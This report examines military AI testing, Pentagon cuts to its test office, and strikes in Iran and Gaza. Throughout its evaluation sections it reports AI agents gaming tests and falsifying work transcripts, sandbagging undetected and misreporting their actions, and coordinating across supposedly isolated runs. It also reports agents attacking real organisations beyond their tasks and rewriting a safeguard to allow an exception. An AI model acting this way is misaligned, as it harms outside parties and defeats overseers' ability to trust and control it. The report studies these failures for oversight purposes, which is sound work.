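A headquarters deciding how much work to leave to Sol would have had estimates ranging from a day and a half to almost seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The test added little to METR's judgment that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which METR based on other benchmarks and the general trend.

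Frontier models besides Sol also cheat. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated.

METR was nevertheless reassured that Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see. OpenAI had noticed it and shared the incidents, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, and it means that a clean test result can't prove a model is well behaved. METR thinks testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehavior.

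Astra, released about two months later, fits that description uncomfortably well. It misbehaved much less than Sol in OpenAI's tests. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and deliberately left a forbidden shortcut available. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In another, the models had to respect a barrier that blocked the task, such as a denied-access message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the second test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have learned that particular test.

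But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. It left less incriminating information in its working notes and, when told to perform badly on purpose, could do so undetected. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this on its own, so its better results may well reflect better behavior.

AISI tested Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely to do this than Sol. Astra had appeared safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests but appeared more dangerous in AISI's, at least for this kind of attack.

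When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell thirtyfold, to 2 in 500. Since a small change in the instructions made this much difference, tests with precise instructions are weak evidence of how a model will behave under vague ones. Armies often tell subordinates what to achieve and leave the method to them, so testers would need to use orders as loosely worded as those commanders give.

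Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. AISI doesn't know how much these suspicions affected the results. If Astra attacked only because it had identified the targets as fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations during tests. The largest attack came from an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened.

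In a test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. The test's designers had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that others were running at the same time and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

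The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had solved their tasks by the intended method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents joined the attack even though their notes show they recognized it was outside their assigned task.

Agents also tampered with the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Testers rely on such records to evaluate an agent, so tampering is a worse problem for them than an ordinary failure.

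Two weeks later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and trick its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

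Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That is a high rate, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left material that later ones found and used. The good record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They had only 44 runs between them. If AISI divided these evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

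AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to find out the worst the models could do. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests, and its evidence is mixed on whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

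In one sense these tests succeeded, because they revealed behavior that nobody had seen so clearly before. But they also put outsiders at risk, because AISI had given its agents an open connection to the rest of the world. The Army, by contrast, clears the range before a missile test in case the missile goes off course. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise, so staff found the problem through general security monitoring, after the agents had been misbehaving on and off for up to three days. AISI then shut everything down within about an hour.

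After the incidents in July, there was another on September 20, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. That is fast for an investigation, but an agent that can act many times a minute can do a lot in that time. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on October 1, after blocking internet access, and that it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

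### A model that failed its tests

Internal tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

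These are the same faults that made the hypothetical planning agent dangerous, since it too marked unfinished work as done. OpenAI found them in testing before customers could use the model, which is good evidence that testing can catch misbehavior in a capable agent. This also complicates the case for insisting on independent tests, because OpenAI ran these tests itself and gave up a planned product launch as a result.

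The decision doesn't show that a developer would do the same under a military deadline. OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it could keep selling the previous model. It also set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Jain described a tradeoff between safety and persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, a quality a headquarters would want. A commander who saw only the finished work might have preferred it to the previous model.

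The faults were also fairly easy to spot, because testers could compare the model's actions with its reports and see that they didn't match. OpenAI's success is weaker evidence that tests would catch a model that hides its misbehavior while being tested.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved the earlier version. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Neither outlet reported whether the new model had passed the tests that its predecessor failed. A military buyer would want to know this first, and Hegseth's 30-day target would leave it little time to find out for itself.

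### What AI can do for the testers

If tests need more trials and more varied scenarios, AI could supply some of them. The largest example is OpenAI's replay of coding tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agents, kept each conversation up to the final step, and had Astra and Sol each redo that step. Another AI model simulated the software tools. An AI monitor then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 meant that a reasonable user would not have expected the action and would strongly object to it, as when an agent switches off a monitoring system.

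Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for emergency changes to a live system, and a safeguard blocked the changes because nobody had reviewed the code. Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

Such behavior occurred in only 0.063% of Astra's tasks, so a test of 300 tasks would have had about an 83% chance of missing it. Simulation on this scale can therefore find faults too rare for any trial run by hand to catch, and can find them before a model reaches users.

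The replay was also fairly realistic. OpenAI showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer ratings of 3 than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's advantage, though a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

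Militaries could copy the replay method for work that already leaves a record, such as supply requests. It is much less useful for war, because a replay can contain only recorded situations. Replaying 50,000 simple requests would not have exposed the hypothetical planning agent's flaw. OpenAI's replay also covered only the last step of each task, so it would miss harm that builds up over weeks.

AI can also create test situations that nobody has recorded. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to generate prompt injections, the hidden instructions that Kane and Chaudhry want military testers to try. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. But OpenAI had also used the automated attacker in training, which gives a model a chance to learn that attacker's patterns. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks collected from its own contests. It estimated that an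 attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The two tests measure different things, but both show that Astra resists attacks better than Sol, though Gray Swan's results give much more reason for caution.

AI-generated tests would probably help most where human testers share an assumption. Patriot's project office assumed that nobody would run a battery for days without a restart. An AI told to vary every condition, including the running time, might well have tested a run that long. Because the fault was in the software's arithmetic, a simulator using the same 24-bit numbers could have simulated 100 hours of operation in minutes. Simulation is weaker when nobody understands the physics well enough to program it, as with the V-22 simulator that could not reproduce the aircraft's loss of control.

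Before resuming training in October, OpenAI also tested its own security by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood, discovered another weakness, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

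The most ambitious idea is automated alignment research, in which AI models would study why models misbehave and how to prevent it. If this worked, understanding might keep up with new models even if human researchers could not. It requires models that do the research honestly. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In its own tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. These results are encouraging, though Apollo's caution about evaluation awareness applies to its figure.

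AI systems that do research honestly could still be wrong. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". Models from one company may also overlook the same things, in which case adding more of them as reviewers may help little. OpenAI used one of its own models to judge whether its simulation was realistic and another to look for signs that Astra was reasoning about its testers.

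Some testing still needs equipment, people and time. A simulator can test a system on a million radar tracks overnight, but it can't show how dust wears down a particular sensor unless someone has measured that wear. It also can't show whether a tired crew will notice a wrong answer in its third month with a new model. Patriot crews came to trust their system over years, and a test of such trust has to run long enough for the trust to develop.

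### From laboratory agents to military systems

None of these tests involved a fielded weapon or a military crew. Most military AI in service is narrow software, for which longer and more varied tests still provide better evidence. Evaluation awareness is no reason to cut that testing.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to solve hacking problems, some of them impossible. A logistics agent would rarely have such a strong reason to break into anything. Military networks are also often separate from the internet, which would have prevented the actions AISI recorded. But a single weak connection can undo that separation, and OpenAI had believed its agents were isolated from one another.

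The milder failures are more likely to carry over to military use. OpenAI tested its models on office work such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that made mistakes easy. Under the default policy, which tells a model when to ask for approval, Astra caused unintended harm in 3.0% of tasks and Sol in 8.0%. Ordinary use would produce lower rates because OpenAI chose difficult cases. But a headquarters during a battle also faces many difficult cases, and its staff have less time to check what an agent has done.

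A rule that an agent must ask permission is useful only if the agent waits for the answer. In AISI's simulated exercise, Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Military testers could easily check for this by leaving some requests unanswered and recording what the agent does next.

Testers also need to see how a model reached its answer. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. Military testers could easily lack the same access. If getting it took an extra year of negotiation, as it sometimes has for Air Force testers, the model would be obsolete before they could read its chain of thought.

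## What has been cut and what has reached combat since 2025

Testing a capable AI agent takes skilled people and time, and the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who check its tests. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop all functions that were redundant or not required by law and shrink its workforce. Three GAO audits published in 2026 show how much assurance the Pentagon has lost since then and how much it already lacked.

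### The independent test office

Published accounts put the cut to DOT&E's staff at between half and three-quarters. According to GAO's count, reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), DOT&E had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, before Hegseth reduced the posts to 30. The office was back up to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times (2026).

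The number of weapon programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Each civilian still has more to do, because the number of programs per filled post rose from 2.5 before the order to about 3.8 afterward. This ratio is rough because GAO's staff figures include administrators and leave out military officers.

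A program's own service can still test it after it leaves the list, but DOT&E no longer checks the test plan or the results. Some programs left for good reasons, such as finished testing, cancellation or a merger with another program. In other cases, DOT&E decided its oversight was no longer necessary. The drop of 92 programs therefore overstates the loss of useful oversight, though it's unclear by how much.

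The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. GAO found a particular gap in electronic warfare. The reorganization also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. Hegseth ended contractor support within seven days, and staff then lost access to test data managed by the contractor for about two months.

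DOT&E also lost seniority, which matters when a tester has to tell a general that a favorite program has failed. Its civilian deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, and lower-ranking staff now do those jobs on top of their own.

Hegseth said the changes would save $300 million a year and remove functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon offered only technical comments on GAO's findings. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganization affected testing, but DOT&E had not delivered it by May 2026.

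Congress had already tried to protect the office's budget. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out his legal duties, including funding for outside research centers. In an August letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. They also said that it had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations from December 2025, and that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31.

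GAO found a higher risk of fielding weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops because of the cuts. Hegseth's supporters can fairly cite the lack of confirmed cases, but it is weak reassurance because an office with fewer assessors will document fewer faults.

### Rapid programs and responsible AI

In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts (14%) on the middle tier of acquisition, a route designed for speed, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO reported that DOT&E staff feared the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but it reported no case of a service doing so. The low coverage may predate Hegseth's order, since the law does not specifically put these programs under DOT&E.

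GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs, or 45%, entered the middle tier with immature technology between 2018 and 2025. Of eight current programs that GAO examined on this point, seven still had immature technology. The MRAP program moved quickly because its technology already worked, an advantage those 18 programs lacked.

Most of those years came before Hegseth took office, so he did not create the problem. So far it seems to have delayed programs more than it has reduced safety, because GAO found programs leaving the middle tier with nothing fit to field. The danger would increase if the Pentagon fielded one of their systems anyway to meet a deadline. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that rapid programs should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, but it has not yet carried this out.

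GAO's October audit covered responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its principles and practices for developing and using AI safely. The division responsible for it had filled three of its ten posts. Military Times (2026) reports that by April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 actions in its implementation plan. A working council meant to help different parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024, under the previous administration, until August 2025.

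The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is partly good news because it means someone had looked. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, KJZZ reports. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the gaps are.

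The Pentagon agreed to address the division's staffing and give the council a charter, but it had done neither by October 22. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was being restructured.

The shortage matters most for frontier models, which need different tests from a missile or a truck. The division started building clearer test processes for AI in the spring of 2026 but then lost staff to a resignation program and a return-to-office order, according to War on the Rocks. DOT&E has not adapted its methods to models that change every few months. As a result, no Pentagon office can independently test generative AI at the scale the department now uses it.

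### What reached combat

Hegseth's seven flagship AI projects were supposed to give their first demonstrations in July 2026. The Pentagon missed the deadline even after removing barriers, and it did not explain where the projects stood. They may have run into technical trouble, or testers may have asked for more time.

The AI that the United States used against Iran came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project has grown into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. By 2026 it also included Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons to use against them.

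American forces carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The first day, with about 1,000 targets, was about three times as busy as the average. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds. A person could not examine the evidence for a target in that time, so a staff working at that pace would need many people deciding at once or would have to leave more of the checking to software.

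The accuracy figures mentioned earlier, 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, date from 2024, well before the campaign. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of its targets because the enemy camouflages them.

These figures do not show how often Maven was wrong in Iran. The software has changed since 2024, and no independent body has published a newer comparison. The figures also measure only whether software can recognize an object in an image. Claude was used to generate and rank targets, and a ranking can be wrong even if the software recognizes every object. No one has published an accuracy figure for generating and ranking targets.

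### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, as summarized in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reports.

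The Pentagon had not released the investigation when Bloomberg described it, so most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held it. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before November 3. Crust News is a minor outlet and hostile to the administration.

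The error started long before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. By 2017 satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the compound, and by 2018 they showed a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026). In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database. The Defense Intelligence Agency was also late in replacing that database, The Decoder reports.

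The pace of the campaign then left less time to catch the mistake. The administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and staff using Maven did in minutes much of the target preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so for the school.

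Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned, misread an image or chose the school on its own, so it would be wrong to count the strike simply as an AI error. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said people kept the final decision on what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Both have an interest in these accounts, but early reporting points the same way. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information.

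By the US account, the same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his officers had used a flawed method to locate the intended target, that the databases used to check targets lacked the embassy's correct address, and that no later review caught either error. China has never accepted this explanation.

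AI probably still contributed to the error at Minab, because it let staff prepare more targets than people could properly check. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare an old satellite image of a site with a recent one, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, about a week's work for a dozen people. A headquarters with a normal staff couldn't do that on the opening day, but it could have checked any fixed site beforehand, and the Minab compound had been in the database for years. The speed of the campaign explains why nobody caught the error on the day, but not why nobody had caught it earlier.

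Misplaced trust also contributed. Patriot crews had trusted what their screens showed, but some staff at Minab seem to have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the intelligence was sound. Maven had not been built to check the age of its data, so the absence of a warning did not show that the data was current.

An operational test might have revealed this problem, but a test of Maven's image recognition would not have, however long it lasted. In an operational test, testers could have planted outdated records among real ones, asked a staff to prepare targets at wartime speed, and counted how many bad records got through. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon ran such a test, or that anyone planned one and then dropped it.

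After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies, so an automatic check was feasible. It is less certain that a check would have caught the school, because the 2019 note was in a disconnected system, but the walls and the playground were visible in commercial images.

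A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding. The mission was judging whether the attackers took enough care to distinguish civilians from soldiers, a duty they had whether or not software helped them.

### Drone boats and Lavender

People sometimes cite the Navy's trouble with drone boats in 2025 as a warning about rushed autonomy. In August, Reuters reported that a software fault had stalled a drone boat during a test off California, and that another boat had run into it and jumped over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water, from which he was rescued. Reuters' sources blamed both software and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems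 and control software from other companies. The Wall Street Journal later reported that more than a dozen drone boats had suddenly stopped during a Navy exercise that May.

These accidents happened in tests and exercises, where faults are supposed to appear, so they are not evidence that skipping tests caused harm in combat. They could even count in favor of early trials at sea. But trials are safer when engineers have first checked ashore that software from different companies works together, and when people stay away from equipment that might move unexpectedly. Nobody has shown publicly that the Navy dropped an earlier check of that kind, but if it did, the accidents would resemble what happened with the V-22 on a smaller scale.

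Lavender, an Israeli system, is closer to combat. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the military had approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding it about 90% accurate. In the 20-second reviews mentioned earlier, officers mostly confirmed only that the person was a man. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

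If the officers are right, somebody tested Lavender for long enough. A 10% error rate in a sample of 300 people puts the true rate between about 7% and 14%. At 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, though Israel did not attack everyone on it. In that case, the harm would have come from officials who knew the error rate and accepted it. More testing would not have changed that unless someone with authority had set a stricter standard. The test compared Lavender's results with the military's own intelligence, so it would have missed errors that both shared.

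### What would trace an accident to a skipped test

Public evidence does not yet show that a skipped AI test led to a combat accident. That would require showing that an AI system's output contributed to the harm, that someone had cut or waived a particular test, and that the test would probably have revealed the problem. Minab meets the first condition at least in part, because staff prepared targets with Maven and relied on it to spot bad intelligence. Nothing published so far meets the other two.

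In the V-22 investigation, GAO could count the missing tests because the program had a written plan to compare with the flights. To do the same for Maven, an auditor would need the test plan for the version that Central Command used, the results, and any waivers, including those from the Barrier Removal Board. If the Pentagon deploys a model within 30 days and nobody first writes down how it should be tested, an auditor may be unable to tell which tests were skipped.

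Investigators would also need logs from the operation showing which model was running, what it displayed about the school, how old the intelligence was, who approved the target, and how long that person spent on it. If Maven moved the site up the list, developers may need to change how it ranks targets. If planners had already chosen the site and Maven only passed the record along, the database and the review need fixing instead.

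We also learn little from one disaster about how often such errors happen. People noticed the Minab strike because it hit a school full of children, while a missile that hits an empty warehouse by mistake may never be reported. The Pentagon could review a random sample of the 13,000 strikes. If it examined 300 and found three that had hit the wrong kind of site, the estimated error rate would be 1%, or about 130 such strikes in the whole campaign, though the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 380. Even that rough range would allow a comparison with earlier wars if their records are good enough.

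Some of this evidence may already exist in classified files. Congress can ask for it, and members of the armed services committees have asked how the Pentagon plans to manage the risk from weaker testing. The quickest figure to obtain might be how many targets Palantir's new checks have disqualified since the strike, because each is a mistake the earlier version of Maven could have let through.
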